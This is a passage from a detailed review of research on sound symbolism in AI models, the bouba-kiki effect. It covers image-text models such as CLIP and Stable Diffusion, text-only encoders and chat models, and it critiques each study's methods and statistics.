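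Two further checks judged the shapes without CLIP's image encoder. In the first, a standard algorithm counted the corners in all 32,400 pictures. Pictures from sharp pseudowords had 12.75 corners on average, and those from round ones had 11.47. The difference is highly statistically significant, but the reported t-statistic of 12.0 corresponds to only about 0.13 standard deviations, so a single picture's corner count is a very weak guide to which kind of word produced it.

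The second check used human judges, who each saw 20 pairs of generated pictures and matched two words to the pictures in each pair. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The 100 participants given "kiki" and "bouba" were right 73% of the time, and the 75 given other pseudowords from the two sets were right 55% of the time. About half of all participants had never heard of the effect, and their results were similar (70% and 56%).

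The paper also gives success rates of 89% and 78% from a regression that treats question identity as a fixed effect. With the usual coding, the intercept of such a regression describes one reference question rather than the average one, so the raw percentages are safer to rely on. They suggest that the pictures carry a clear signal for the famous pair and a faint one for new words.

To check whether Stable Diffusion had simply learned about the famous pair "kiki" and "bouba", Alper and Averbuch-Elor searched the roughly two billion English captions in LAION, its training data, for any that contained both words. They found 12. They cite other work in which Stable Diffusion did poorly at depicting concepts with fewer than 10,000 examples, and when they prompted it for pictures of the experiment, it produced nothing recognisable. Three other image generators also gave above-chance geometric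 scores, between .59 and .63, and one of them, GALIP, was not trained on LAION. Their scores may be lower because of noise, since each word had only one picture instead of 50.

These results make it unlikely that a stored description of the experiment produced the pictures, but ordinary associations of the two words could still explain them. "Kiki" is also a name, for example, and a search for captions containing both words would not show which pictures usually accompany the name.

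### Giving the model a shape to name

In the classic experiments, people see a shape and then choose a word. Tessa Verhoef, Kiana Shahrasbi and Tom Kouwenhoven of Leiden University kept this order in *What does Kiki look like?*. They used 17 pairs of images, with one curved and one jagged image in each pair. One pair was Köhler's, eight came from later experiments with people, and eight were the computer-generated pairs described earlier, in which the two images differ only in the lines that join the points.

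The words came from an experiment in which people invented names for such shapes. Three consonants that suggest roundness (*m, n, l*) and three that suggest sharpness (*t, k, p*) combine with three vowels of each kind to make 36 syllables, such as "loo" and "kee". For each image, CLIP and two other open models, ViLT and BLIP2, assigned a probability to each syllable as the completion of the sentence "The label for this image is …". GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, chose a syllable directly.

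ViLT showed no clear preference, and BLIP2 favoured the same type of syllable whatever the shape. CLIP and GPT-4o tended to match syllables to shapes as people do. The odds that CLIP's top choice contained *m*, *n* or *l* were about a sixth as high for jagged images as for curved ones. With only 34 images, this estimate is very uncertain, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about a fiftieth to nearly one.

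CLIP showed no reliable effect across the probabilities of all the syllables, although the averages leaned slightly in the expected direction. Top choices are harder to interpret when a model gives some words high probabilities whatever the image, as CLIP did with "bouba". If "bouba" had a similarity of .30 to a rounded shape and .28 to a spiky one, and "kiki" had .20 and .22, each word would fit the expected shape better, but "bouba" would be the top choice for both. An analysis of all the probabilities can detect such a pattern, so the lack of a reliable effect there is stronger evidence against a correspondence in CLIP than the same result from top choices would be.

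Kouwenhoven and the same two colleagues then ran a larger test on two versions of CLIP. One uses a ResNet, an older type of image network that applies small filters across the picture. The other uses a vision transformer (ViT), which divides the picture into patches and relates them to each other. The researchers kept the 17 image pairs but put the words in ten different sentences and added the three-syllable pseudowords from *Kiki or Bouba?*. The model had to get both images in a pair right, so chance was 25%.

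CLIP succeeded about 80% of the time with ordinary adjectives, which shows that the line drawings are not too unusual for it and that the method can detect a link between a word and a shape. With pseudowords, the results were mostly at chance. A few combinations did better, such as the ViT version with two-syllable words in "This drawing is …", but no set of pseudowords did so consistently across the ten sentences.

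Kouwenhoven and colleagues also noticed that the models kept choosing the same few words for different images. They attribute the chance-level scores to this, since a model that gives both images of a pair the same word can't get both right. This is probably not the whole reason, because by their measure of variety the models also used only a small part of the adjective list, yet still matched the adjectives correctly.

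Another difficulty is that CLIP splits text into fragments from a fixed vocabulary instead of reading it letter by letter, so "kitaki" might become "kit" and "aki". The fragments can have associations of their own that a person reading the whole word would not notice. This may weaken any effect of the letters, but the embedding probe found such an effect despite the same splitting.

### Which part of the picture counts

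The second experiment by Kouwenhoven and colleagues used Grad-CAM, the source of the attention maps mentioned earlier. The network's last image-processing layer consists of many feature maps. Each is a coarse grid that records how strongly some visual pattern is present at each place. Grad-CAM starts from a score S, in this case the cosine similarity between the picture and a word, and calculates how much S would change with a small change in each cell of each map. Averaging these values over the cells of map k gives the map's weight:

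αₖ = average over all cells of ∂S/∂Aₖ

Here Aₖ is the value in a cell of map k. The heat at any place in the picture is then the weighted sum of the maps at that place, with negative values set to zero:

heat = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

A region is hot if it contains patterns that raise the similarity to the word. This is the original method, for networks like ResNet, and the ViT version needs an adaptation based on its last attention block.

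The experimenters added up the heat in each half of the side-by-side pictures and took the half with the higher total as the model's choice. For "bouba" and "kiki", and for "maluma" and "takete", neither version of CLIP reliably exceeded the 25% expected from guessing on both words. The results were similar for the larger sets of pseudowords. Only the ViT version passed the check with adjectives, so only its failure is good evidence that the association is missing.

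Adding up the heat also has drawbacks. Low heat over a large area can outweigh high heat at the tips of the spikes, since fifty cells with a heat of 0.2 add up to 10 and ten cells with a heat of 0.9 add up to only 9. The sample maps that Kouwenhoven and colleagues inspected were also often hottest in the middle of a shape or in the empty background. They cite a finding that vision transformers use uninformative background patches as a kind of working memory, in which case the heat there would be unrelated to what the patch depicts.

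Position also affected the models' choices. After the two shapes swapped places, the ResNet version chose the same shape as before in 77% of cases and the ViT version in 73.5%. Random choices would match half the time. About a quarter of the choices therefore depended on position. These influences could hide a weak bouba-kiki effect but would not create a false one.

### Japanese words for round things

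*Kiki or Bouba?* takes its letter classes from research on English. It also tests a multilingual image generator with prompts in Finnish, Indonesian, Hungarian and Lithuanian, where the geometric AUC ranged from .60 to .73. Iida and Funakura (2024), in *Investigating Iconicity in Vision-and-Language Models*, repeated the procedure with Japanese versions of CLIP and Stable Diffusion, and it failed. The geometric AUC was .43 for CLIP and .51 for Stable Diffusion. The phonetic AUC was .69 for CLIP but .37 for Stable Diffusion.

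Both Japanese models still placed the consonants in a consistent order, with *p* and *s* towards the round end and *g* towards the sharp end, the reverse of the English classes. Iida and Funakura trace this to Japanese ideophones, words that depict a sensation through their sound. Examples with *p* are "pocha-pocha" (chubby), "puyo-puyo" (fat) and "puku-puku" (puffing up). Those with *g* include "giza-giza" (serrated) and "gotsu-gotsu" (rugged), and "sube-sube", with an *s*, means smooth. If the models learned from such words, their scores reflect the vocabulary of Japanese rather than a universal link between sound and shape.

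The explanation fits well, but Iida and Funakura arrived at it after seeing the results, and a large vocabulary of ideophones contains examples that would support many possible patterns. A stronger test would be to predict the order of the consonants from a dictionary before scoring the models.

Despite this failure, the Japanese models may still show the bouba-kiki effect in its original form. The Japanese CLIP scored consonants made with the lips (*b, m, p*) as rounder than others, and those made at the back of the mouth (*k, g*) as sharper. This fits the usual matching of "bouba" with round shapes and "kiki" with sharp ones, which Japanese listeners share. The AUC was low because the English classes put *p* with the sharp letters and *g* with the round ones.

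Iida and Funakura also question the adjective probe. The summed vectors for the sharp adjectives and for the round ones have a cosine similarity of about .93 in English and .98 in Japanese. Because the two sums are so similar, Iida and Funakura doubt that subtracting one from the other gives a direction that represents shape.

The subtraction can still give a useful direction when the two sums are very similar, because most of the similarity comes from wording that all the phrases share, which the subtraction removes. In the invented example above, "spiky" and "round" had a similarity of .96, and the difference between them still sorted the pseudowords. But the more similar the sums are, the more the direction depends on small accidents in the choice of adjectives. If the two sums are equally long, their difference is a fifth of that length at a similarity of .98, compared with about three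 eighths at .93. The Japanese lists also have ten round adjectives but eight sharp ones, so the subtraction leaves some of the shared wording behind. A poor direction might therefore explain part of the Japanese failure. One could check this by testing whether the direction sorts familiar objects, such as cactuses and balloons, before applying it to invented words.

### The famous pair against new ones

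Loakman, Li and Lin (2024), in *With Ears to See and Eyes to Hear*, gave the naming task to chat models that accept images: GPT-4, Gemini Pro and three sizes of the open model LLaVA. They used 50 pictures of spiky and rounded things, such as cats, chairs and ghosts, made with the image generator DALL-E 3, rather than abstract outlines. The model saw one picture and chose between two names. They asked each question twice, once with the names in each order. Ten English speakers did the same task, and their majority vote served as the answer key.

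A parallel experiment used tiny and huge versions of the same things. The names were Sapir's "mil" and "mal" and six new pairs, such as "zil" and "zal". Some prompts were "informed", meaning they included the information that the task was about sound symbolism and that a name's sound can be related to shape or size. The table shows how often the two commercial models agreed with the majority. Human agreement is given as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

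| Names | Human agreement | GPT-4 | GPT-4, informed | Gemini | Gemini, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kiki" and "bouba" | .73 | 86% | 88% | 60% | 63% |
| Six new pairs for shape | .63 to .75 | 47.8% | 48.2% | 49.3% | 57.3% |
| "Mil" and "mal" | .53 | 50% | 76% | 58% | 75% |
| Six new pairs for size | .25 to .58 | 58.5% | 76.5% | 52.2% | 61.8% |

GPT-4's results for shape are among the clearest signs of memorisation in any of these studies. It agreed with people on 86% of the choices between "kiki" and "bouba" but did no better than chance, on average, with new pairs of words. People agreed with each other about equally well on both, so the new pairs were not simply poor examples. GPT-4 had probably learned what people say about the two famous words without learning a preference that extends to other words.

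Agreement varied widely between word pairs. With "penape" and "gunogu", GPT-4 agreed with people only 29% of the time, and 22% after it had been told about sound symbolism. Scores so far below 50% mean that the model's preference was the opposite of people's. Loakman and colleagues suspect that this came from other associations the words had in its training data. The pair is also less clear-cut than the others, because "penape" contains an *n*, which Alper and Averbuch-Elor class as a round letter.

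All three sizes of LLaVA averaged between 49% and 52% over the six new pairs for shape. They tended to choose whichever name came first, and averaging over the two orders pulls their scores towards 50%. The middle-sized version's scores on individual pairs ranged from 35% to 63%.

The models did better on size, especially with the informed prompt, which raised GPT-4's agreement on "zil" and "zal" from 58% to 93%. Loakman and colleagues conclude that the models understand how sound relates to size but had been attending to other features of the pictures. It is at least as plausible that the models applied a textbook rule, learned from text about Sapir's work, that *i* suggests small things and *a* large ones. The informed prompt names the phenomenon, much as Bose's prompts named the Asch experiment, and so could have cued that rule. People were far less uniform, with an agreement of only .25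 on this pair, so a model that matches the majority on 93% of such choices is following the rule more strictly than people do.

### Newer models

*Extending Cross-Modal Association Research* (Kras, 2025) is a Leiden master's thesis supervised by Verhoef. Kras extended the tests to two open models from autumn 2024, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Ai2's Molmo. In one experiment, the model rated from 0 to 100 how well a pseudoword such as "mohloo" or "taypay" described one of 34 shapes. In another, it chose a name from a list of round-sounding words and then one from a list of sharp-sounding words, and Kras compared its confidence in the two choices. Molmo can also mark points in an image, so in a third experiment Kras asked it to point to the "lohmah" in a picture of a curved shape and a jagged one. The model gives a definite location, which avoids some of the problems with heat maps. Kras found only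 weak and inconsistent evidence of the effect.

*Cross-Modal Associations in Creativity* (Illion, Wang and Gabora, 2026) reports a much less controlled study of the most recent models. Twenty people, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each invented words and made a picture for each one, producing 180 pairs in total. The researchers removed unsuitable items, such as pictures of known objects, and sorted the rest into sets of ten words and ten pictures. Another 25 people, ChatGPT 5.3 and Gemini 3.0 then tried to match the words to the pictures. People matched about 20% correctly, ChatGPT 40% and Gemini 50%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

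Illion and colleagues suggest that AI may be better than people at recognising associations that people find meaningful. However, a model could find the right picture without linking sound to shape. The sets mixed scanned drawings by students with pictures made by ChatGPT and Gemini, and the style of a picture or an invented word may reveal its source. A model that sorted the words and pictures correctly into the three sources and then guessed within each would get three of the ten pairs right on average, or 30%. The models scored higher, so they probably used other cues as well, but these could have been mood, colour or a resemblance to real words. The study did not vary the sounds of the words separately from any of these.

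Each of the two models was also best at matching its own pairs, whereas people did no better with pairs made by people. A model may interpret words much as it invents them, which would help it recover its own pairings whether or not anyone else shared them.

Controlled tests with pictures and written pseudowords have covered CLIP, models from 2021 to 2023 (such as ViLT, BLIP2 and LLaVA), the GPT-4 and Gemini Pro generation, and the open models of autumn 2024. The results for ChatGPT 5.2 and 5.3 and Gemini 3.0 come from a task that doesn't isolate sound and shape. Later multimodal models are much more capable in other ways, so the older results are a weak basis for predicting how they would do on the controlled tests.

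### How far the results conflict

Much of the dispute about CLIP arises because the tests compare different things. The probe in *Kiki or Bouba?* found that an invented word's letters affect which real adjectives CLIP places it near. The Leiden experiments found that CLIP does not reliably choose such words for a picture. Both can be true, because a link between "bodubo" and "plump" may be too weak to decide which of 162 or more pseudowords best fits a drawing. The Japanese results fit this account too, since the letters a model associates with roundness seem to depend on the vocabulary it learned from.

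Stable Diffusion's results are harder to reconcile with the negative ones, because its pictures did differ in shape. One possible explanation is that the tests differ in power to detect a small effect. Alper and Averbuch-Elor averaged 50 pictures for each of 648 words. The Leiden tests had 17 image pairs and counted a pair as correct only if both images were right. A model that chose a suitable word for each image 55% of the time would get both right in about 30% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. With 17 pairs, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so a single run could not distinguish the two. Rewording the sentence around the same images adds little independent evidence. The Leiden results rule out an effect as strong as CLIP's response to ordinary adjectives, but not one as small as the 55% that human judges scored with Stable Diffusion's pictures.

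The teams also tested different models. Alper and Averbuch-Elor used OpenCLIP, a reimplementation of CLIP that was trained on about two billion captioned pictures and has 340 million parameters (adjustable numbers) in its text encoder alone. The CLIP model in *What does Kiki look like?* has 151 million parameters in total and was trained on 400 million pictures. A larger model trained on more data might have a stronger association, and these experiments can't show whether the results differ for that reason or because the methods differ. Running the Leiden naming task on OpenCLIP, with several hundred new image pairs and the same pseudowords, would separate the two explanations.

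## Sound symbolism in models trained only on text

One encoder in *Kiki or Bouba?* that was trained only on text, without images or audio, separated "sharp" pseudowords such as "kitaki" from "round" ones such as "bodubo" almost as well as CLIP did. Writing can carry sound symbolism in several ways, some of which have little to do with how words sound.

### How an invented word gets a meaning from text

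*Do LLMs Agree with Humans on Emotional Associations to Nonsense Words?* (Miyakawa, Matsuhira and colleagues, 2024) compares the emotions that people and GPT-4 associate with 272 invented words. Both linked the word "roice" strongly with joy, with scores of at least .85 on a scale from 0 to 1. A language model could arrive at that association in any of four ways.

The vocabulary itself may contain the pattern. If *oi* were more common in pleasant English words than in unpleasant ones, a model would pick up the tendency while learning to predict text and apply it to "roice".

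Spelling also records pronunciation, if imperfectly. A reader can tell that "roice" rhymes with "voice" and "choice" without hearing it. A model can learn which words rhyme from poems, song lyrics and the phonetic transcriptions in dictionaries, and then apply what it has learned about one spelling to another that sounds the same.

An invented word can suggest a meaning because part of it resembles a real word. GPT-4 explained "roice" by saying that it sounds like "rejoice". It also linked "juy" to "joy", and "voathe", its choice for disgust, to "loathe". These links don't require sound symbolism, because they could exist even in a language where the sounds of words had nothing to do with their meanings.

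Finally, some texts describe sound symbolism. GPT-4 added that "roice" has a soft sound because of its *r* and *oi*, a remark that could appear in a book about poetry. *Iconicity in Large Language Models* lists academic work, literary analysis, poetry and children's books as sources from which a model can learn about sound symbolism.

GPT-4's explanations are weak evidence of how it reached its answers, because a model can give a plausible reason for an answer it reached in some other way. A more informative test would compare invented words that contain the same sounds but differ in whether they resemble a real word.

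### The signal in real vocabularies

The broadest evidence that vocabularies contain such patterns comes from a 2016 study by Damián Blasi and colleagues, who analysed 100 words in 4,298 languages. Kowalczyk (2026) reports in *Magnitude symbolism without sound* that they found a clear link between smallness and the vowel *i*, among other associations. Zhao notes that the associations recur even after controls for shared ancestry and contact between languages, so they are unlikely to have been inherited from a common source.

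These are only tendencies. The English word "big" has an *i* and "small" has an *a*, the reverse of the usual pattern. A model can learn the link between vowels and size only if the tendency holds across many other words.

Information theory offers a way to measure such tendencies in bits, which Tiago Pimentel and colleagues applied to vocabularies in 2019. The measure is the amount by which knowing a word's meaning reduces the uncertainty about its form:

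I(form; meaning) = H(form) − H(form | meaning)

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 0 for an outcome that is already certain. If form and meaning are unrelated, the two entropies are equal and their difference is 0.

Suppose a language has equal numbers of words for sharp things and round things, and every word starts with either *k* or *b*. Overall, half the words start with each letter, so H(form) is 1 bit. Now suppose that 60% of the words for sharp things start with *k* and 60% of those for round things start with *b*. Once the meaning is known, the remaining uncertainty is:

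−(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) = 0.97 bits

Meaning therefore accounts for only 0.03 bits out of 1. Yet someone who guessed a word's meaning from its first letter would be right 60% of the time. With three independent clues this strong, going with the majority would be right 65% of the time. A vocabulary can be almost entirely arbitrary by this measure and still have enough of a pattern to produce the modest success rates in many of these experiments.

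The measure counts every link between form and meaning, including the *-er* in "teacher" and "baker". The same problem affects *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics* (2026), in which a computational model predicts the meanings of Polish words from their forms, and forms from meanings, with high accuracy. The model receives no information about stems or endings, but it can still learn Polish's many grammatical endings, which are not sound symbolism. Such results show that form carries information about meaning, but not how much of that information resembles the link between "bouba" and roundness.

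### How tokens help and hinder

A language model receives text as numbers that stand for tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. The program that splits text into tokens, called a tokeniser, often uses byte-pair encoding. This method starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large collection of text. In English, *t* and *h* might become *th*, then *th* and *e* become *the*. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare and invented words usually remain in several pieces.

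The tokens that make up a word can give it a meaning. Suppose one tokeniser splits "roice" into *r* and *oice*, and "rejoice" into *rej* and *oice*. The shared token would directly link the two words in the model. If another tokeniser splits "roice" into *ro* and *ice*, the second token is a real word associated with cold. Models using these two tokenisers could then treat "roice" differently for reasons unrelated to its sound.

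In Chinese, tokens can carry meaning. Many characters contain a radical, a component that often hints at what the character means. In *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, Haslett (2025) explains that characters with the same radical tend to share their first one or two bytes when stored on a computer, so they often begin with the same token. The character's shape and the way computers store it can thus give a model a clue to its meaning.

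Tokens can also hide the pattern in a vocabulary. If "kite", "spike" and "prick" are each a single token, their token numbers don't show that all three words contain a *k*. The model has to infer their spelling from other evidence, such as texts that spell words out. An invented word like "kitaki" is split into several tokens. The model may have learned about sharpness mainly from whole words and must apply it to pieces that rarely stood for anything sharp. In *Iconicity in Large Language Models*, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often made factual mistakes about the words they were discussing, such as counting two syllables where there were three. Models that receive tokens instead of letters would be expected to make such mistakes.

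Kowalczyk tested how tokens influence judgments of size. The test used 40 two-syllable pseudowords, such as "ibib", from a 2010 study of 103 speakers of Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean. The prompt described a speaker of an unknown language who finds a jewel in a box and says how large it looks, and the model had to guess the size on a scale from 1 to 4. Kowalczyk averaged the possible answers, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, so a model that split its probability equally between "2" and "3" would score 2.5.

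Each word appeared in normal spelling, in the phonetic alphabet, and in the phonetic alphabet with spaces between the sounds. The spaces should make the tokeniser treat each sound separately. Spacing made the judgments on the four-point scale less variable, but not always more human-like. Like people, GPT-4o-mini rated words with front vowels (such as *i*) as smaller than words with back vowels (such as *o*) in all three formats. But when the sounds were separated, it also rated vowels made with the tongue high as larger than those made with the tongue low, the reverse of the usual human pattern. Qwen3.5-9B showed the same reversal, most strongly in the spaced format.

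Kowalczyk takes the clearer results with phonetic symbols as a sign that the models respond to features of sound and are not just recalling words from training. But these symbols appear mostly in dictionaries and in writing about language, including sound symbolism, so they may instead prompt a model to apply what linguists have written. Separating the letters of the normal spelling, as in "i b i b", would reduce this problem.

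### Text encoders compared with CLIP

Alper and Averbuch-Elor ran their embedding probe on four small text-only encoders. Other researchers had trained these models to give similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings, so cosine similarity is a sensible measure for them. The table gives the geometric scores for pseudowords and the phonetic scores for adjectives. The last column shows how many percentile points sharper "kiki" scored than "bouba".

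| Encoder | Parameters | Geometric AUC | Phonetic AUC | "Kiki" minus "bouba" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 109 million | .76 | .82 | 42 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 82 million | .74 | .71 | 62 |
| MiniLM | 33 million | .53 | .57 | 60 |
| ALBERT | 2 million | .50 | .54 | 44 |
| CLIP | 340 million | .77 | .98 | 52 |

The two larger text-only encoders have about the same geometric score as CLIP, so an encoder can link the letters of invented words with shape adjectives without being trained on pictures. The two smaller encoders score close to the .50 expected by chance.

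The last column shows that MiniLM and ALBERT place "kiki" well to the sharp side of "bouba", even though they barely separate the other sharp and round pseudowords. This may be luck, since two words ranked at random would be at least 60 points apart in the expected direction 8% of the time. It may also come from other associations of the two words, which is another reason not to rely on this famous pair.

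CLIP is clearly ahead on the phonetic scores, but these are harder to interpret because they depend on only ten sharp and ten round adjectives. If the adjectives were ordered randomly, the AUC would fall between about .24 and .76 in 95% of cases. MPNet's .82 is outside this range, but DistilRoBERTa's .71 is not.

The two scores are closely related. As before, d is the direction from round to sharp adjectives, and p is the direction from round to sharp pseudowords. Comparing every sharp pseudoword with d, adding up the results and subtracting the results for the round ones gives p · d. Doing the same with the adjectives and p gives d · p, which is the same number. Apart from scaling, both scores therefore measure one overall association. They can differ only because individual adjectives scatter around it more or less widely than individual pseudowords do. MPNet's lower phonetic score may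 mean that its adjectives differ from one another in ways unrelated to shape, so it does not necessarily mean that its overall link between letters and shape is weaker than CLIP's.

Spelling alone could explain part of the phonetic score, because "spiky" shares letters with the sharp pseudowords and "round" with the round ones. But a rule that counts the sharp letters in each adjective and subtracts the round ones reaches an AUC of only .59. MiniLM and ALBERT score about the same, so their phonetic scores are not evidence of anything beyond spelling.

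MPNet's ranking of real nouns seems to reflect both their spelling and the shapes of the things they name. "Hexagon" and "pinecone" rank at the sharp end, as their shapes would suggest, but so does "skateboarder". The round end includes "baboon", "mongoose" and "hobo", which have round letters but do not name especially round things.

The comparison uses the same pseudowords, adjectives, phrases and formulas for all five encoders, but it does not control for size, architecture, tokeniser or training text. CLIP has about three times as many parameters as MPNet and was trained on image captions, which describe shapes more often than ordinary prose does. Any of these differences could hide a real benefit of training on pictures or create a false one. The apparent effect of size among the text-only encoders is based on only four models, which also differ in design. The paper lists MPNet and DistilRoBERTa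 under the same download name, probably by mistake, which makes the test harder to repeat exactly.

Alper and Averbuch-Elor leave open how much text and images each contribute. Researchers could isolate the contribution of images by training the same encoder twice on the same captions, once with the images and once without.

### Asking chat models

Researchers can prompt models with the same questions they ask people. In an early example, Cai and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT and Vicuna, another chat model, associate the sound of an invented word with a shape or a gender. Miyakawa and colleagues cite this study as a sign that language models can help estimate people's impressions of such words, and they extended the idea to emotions.

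GPT-4 was given four invented words at a time and chose the one it associated most with an emotion, such as joy, and the one it associated least. Each word appeared in 24 sets. A word's score was its number of "most" choices minus its number of "least" choices, divided by 24 and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An earlier study had collected ratings from 120 English speakers in the same way.

GPT-4's scores correlated with people's at .40, averaged over six emotions. People agreed with each other more closely, with a correlation of about .68 between two halves of the human ratings. A simpler statistical model trained on emotion ratings of real words had reached at most .17.

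The correlation was highest for disgust (.47) and lowest for surprise (.26). Miyakawa and colleagues suggest that disgust has more real words that an invented word can resemble, such as "filth" for "fliche" and "gross" for "groose". If so, much of the agreement between people and GPT-4 may come from these resemblances. People differed little in how surprising they found the words, which would lower the correlation for surprise however GPT-4 rated them.

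In *Iconicity in Large Language Models*, GPT-4 had to invent words as well as judge them. The experimenters told it about a fictional South American tribe whose language uses sound symbolism and asked it to translate 68 ordinary words into that language. For "movement" it produced "looana", with the explanation that long vowels and flowing consonants suggest motion. The experimenters then showed people two real words with their translations and asked them to match each word to its translation, so guessing would be right half the time.

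| Guessers | Words from Czech prompts | Words from German prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Czech speakers | 66.7% | 65.8% |
| German speakers | 68.7% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4 | 75.1% | 80.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.5% | 82.2% |

In the earlier test with distant natural languages, Czech speakers scored only 57.3% for Turkish, 60.0% for Japanese and 60.9% for Hindi. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did at least as well as GPT-4, so the models cannot have succeeded mainly by recognising their own inventions.

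The models' strongest measured cue was word length. They did better when the longer invented word belonged to the longer Czech or German word. GPT-4, for example, matched "éró" with the Czech word for "again" because both were short and simple. People used this cue too, but it depends on the length of a translation, not on whether the sounds of a word suggest its meaning. Both people and models also did better when the real and invented words sounded similar. The experiment shows that GPT-4 can invent words whose meanings people can partly guess, and sound symbolism is only one of the reasons.

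The experimenters doubt that the models relied solely on linguistics texts, because the models' explanations did not mention any. This is weak evidence, since a model could apply a rule from a textbook without citing it. GPT-4's explanations also changed between tasks. It explained that it invented "Sheteshee" for "eastern" to evoke birdsong and rustling leaves at sunrise, but when guessing the word's meaning it gave other reasons, such as that the word sounded Semitic or exotic.

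Researchers have also asked models to rate how much real words resemble their meanings, a property called iconicity. "Zigzag" scores high and "menu" scores low. Loakman and colleagues tested GPT-4 on more than 14,000 English words and found that its ratings correlated with people's at .537. An earlier study, *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, found a correlation of .575.

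A more recent comparison was less favourable. In *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026) had four models rate 21 features of 695 words that children learn early. Every model's concreteness ratings correlated with people's at more than .82. Iconicity and arousal were among the worst-matched features, and no model reached .45 for arousal.

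Hagihara and Miyazawa suggest that the models do badly on iconicity because they have no experience of speaking, whereas the human raters said each word aloud. But GPT-4 had no such experience either, and it reached a moderate correlation in the two earlier studies. The choice of words may matter more, because the list included 111 function words, such as "of" and "because", on which models and people agreed least across the features overall. The models also had to rate all 695 words in a single prompt, which may have lowered the quality of their answers.

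A model that rates iconicity poorly may still be sensitive to sound symbolism, because rating iconicity is a different task from guessing what an invented word means. A person, for example, can feel that "looana" suits movement without being able to say how strongly the sound of "menu" resembles a menu.

Zhao's three models rated thousands of invented words on nine scales, including size, brightness, speed and weight. The words formed 4,420 pairs, such as "brev" and "brov", that differed in only one letter, so the difference in ratings within a pair estimates that letter's effect. On average, *i* made words seem small, bright and fast, while *o* made them seem large, dark and heavy.

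English readers then chose between the two words in each pair. They picked the word the models predicted on 85.3% of trials when Zhao had selected pairs with large effects, and on 65.7% when the test covered all 220 letter combinations. The lower figure is a better guide to letters in general.

Zhao's design also helps to separate the effect of the letters from the effect of resemblance to real words. Each combination of letters appeared in two pairs of words, and people's preferences in the two pairs correlated at .83. If "brev" had seemed small only because it recalls "brief", the preference for *e* should not have carried over to an unrelated pair.

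Rare letters had some influence of their own. When a pair of words contained one of the six rarest letters, such as *z* or *x*, readers chose the word with the rarer letter as the spikier one 80.8% of the time. A text-only model could learn this easily, because text shows how often each letter occurs. But rarity cannot explain most of the results, since adjusting for it changed the human effect by at most 4.6 percentage points.

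Models and people may both learn these meanings letter by letter. Zhao used the way the mouth forms each consonant to predict ratings, and the predictions were good for a new pair of familiar letters (a correlation of .87) but much poorer for a letter left out of the analysis (.49). *Do Sound Symbolism Effects for Written Words Relate to Individual Phonemes* likewise concludes that people's responses to written pseudowords depend on individual speech sounds, not on broad associations between sound and meaning. A model that treated *m* and *n* as unrelated symbols would learn this way, but people show the same pattern, so it does not reveal whether the meanings were learned from text or by ear.

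### Models that have learned only from text

Most of the models in these prompting studies accept images, so they must have been trained on images at some stage. Hagihara and Miyazawa describe language models as "relying solely on linguistic knowledge", but two of the four models they tested are versions of GPT-4o, which accepts images. The table sorts the models by whether they accept images.

| Study | Accept images | Text-only |
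|---|---|---|
| Miyakawa and colleagues | GPT-4 | none |
| *Iconicity in Large Language Models* | GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | none |
| Hagihara and Miyazawa | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 (two sizes) |
| Zhao | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.3, OLMo 2 |
| Kowalczyk | GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3.5-9B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |

Results from GPT-4 cannot establish that text is enough, even if text is the more likely source of what it knows about "roice".

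Zhao's supporting data provide the most direct comparison between text-only models and models that accept images. On 440 pairs of words, the three models that accept images agreed with the majority of readers on 72.3% to 78.9% of pairs. Among the text-only models, Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, agreed on 65.8%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. OLMo 2, with 13 billion, agreed on 56.1%, but its ratings were so inconsistent that their two halves correlated at only .03.

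Llama's result is good evidence that a model can learn some of these associations from text alone. The gap between Llama and the other three models may come from training on images, but it may equally come from model size or the amount and quality of training text, which the developers of those three models have not disclosed.

Kowalczyk's results suggest that images are not the deciding factor. DeepSeek-V3.1, a text-only model with 671 billion parameters, rated words with voiced consonants, such as *b* and *d*, as larger than words with voiceless ones, such as *p* and *t*. When it had to choose between "small" and "large", it also rated words with low vowels, such as *a*, as larger than words with high vowels. Both effects match the usual human pattern. Qwen3.5-9B, which accepts images but is far smaller, reversed the vowel pattern and showed no reliable effect of voicing. GPT-4o-mini matched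 people most closely overall. The study included only one text-only model and 40 words, so it cannot show how much model size or images matter, but DeepSeek's answers are further evidence that part of the effect requires neither sound nor images.

None of these tests can show whether the text-only models learned the associations from the vocabulary or from what linguists have written about sound symbolism. OLMo 2 is the most useful model for this question, because its developers have published its training data. Researchers could remove passages about sound symbolism, train the model again and see whether the associations remain. They would need a larger version than the one Zhao tested, whose ratings were too unreliable to show whether the associations had weakened.

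## Sound and shape in models that process speech

Image-text and text-only models receive "bouba" as a spelling, whereas psychologists often study the bouba–kiki effect with spoken words. Skilled readers automatically activate a word's sound as they read it, but they also see its written form. In an experiment reported in *Size Sound Symbolism Modulates Linguistic Processing*, pseudowords with more "large" speech sounds also took up more width on the screen, so readers could have judged size partly by width. A repeat with spoken words gave largely the same results, which makes that explanation unlikely. Cuskley, Simner and Kirby (2015), in *Phonological and orthographic influences in the bouba–kiki effect*, raise a similar objection about the letter shapes of "bouba" and "kiki".

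Researchers can play a speech model the same recordings that people heard. This rules out spelling as an explanation and lets them check whether the model responds to the same features of the sound as people do.

### The cues in the sound

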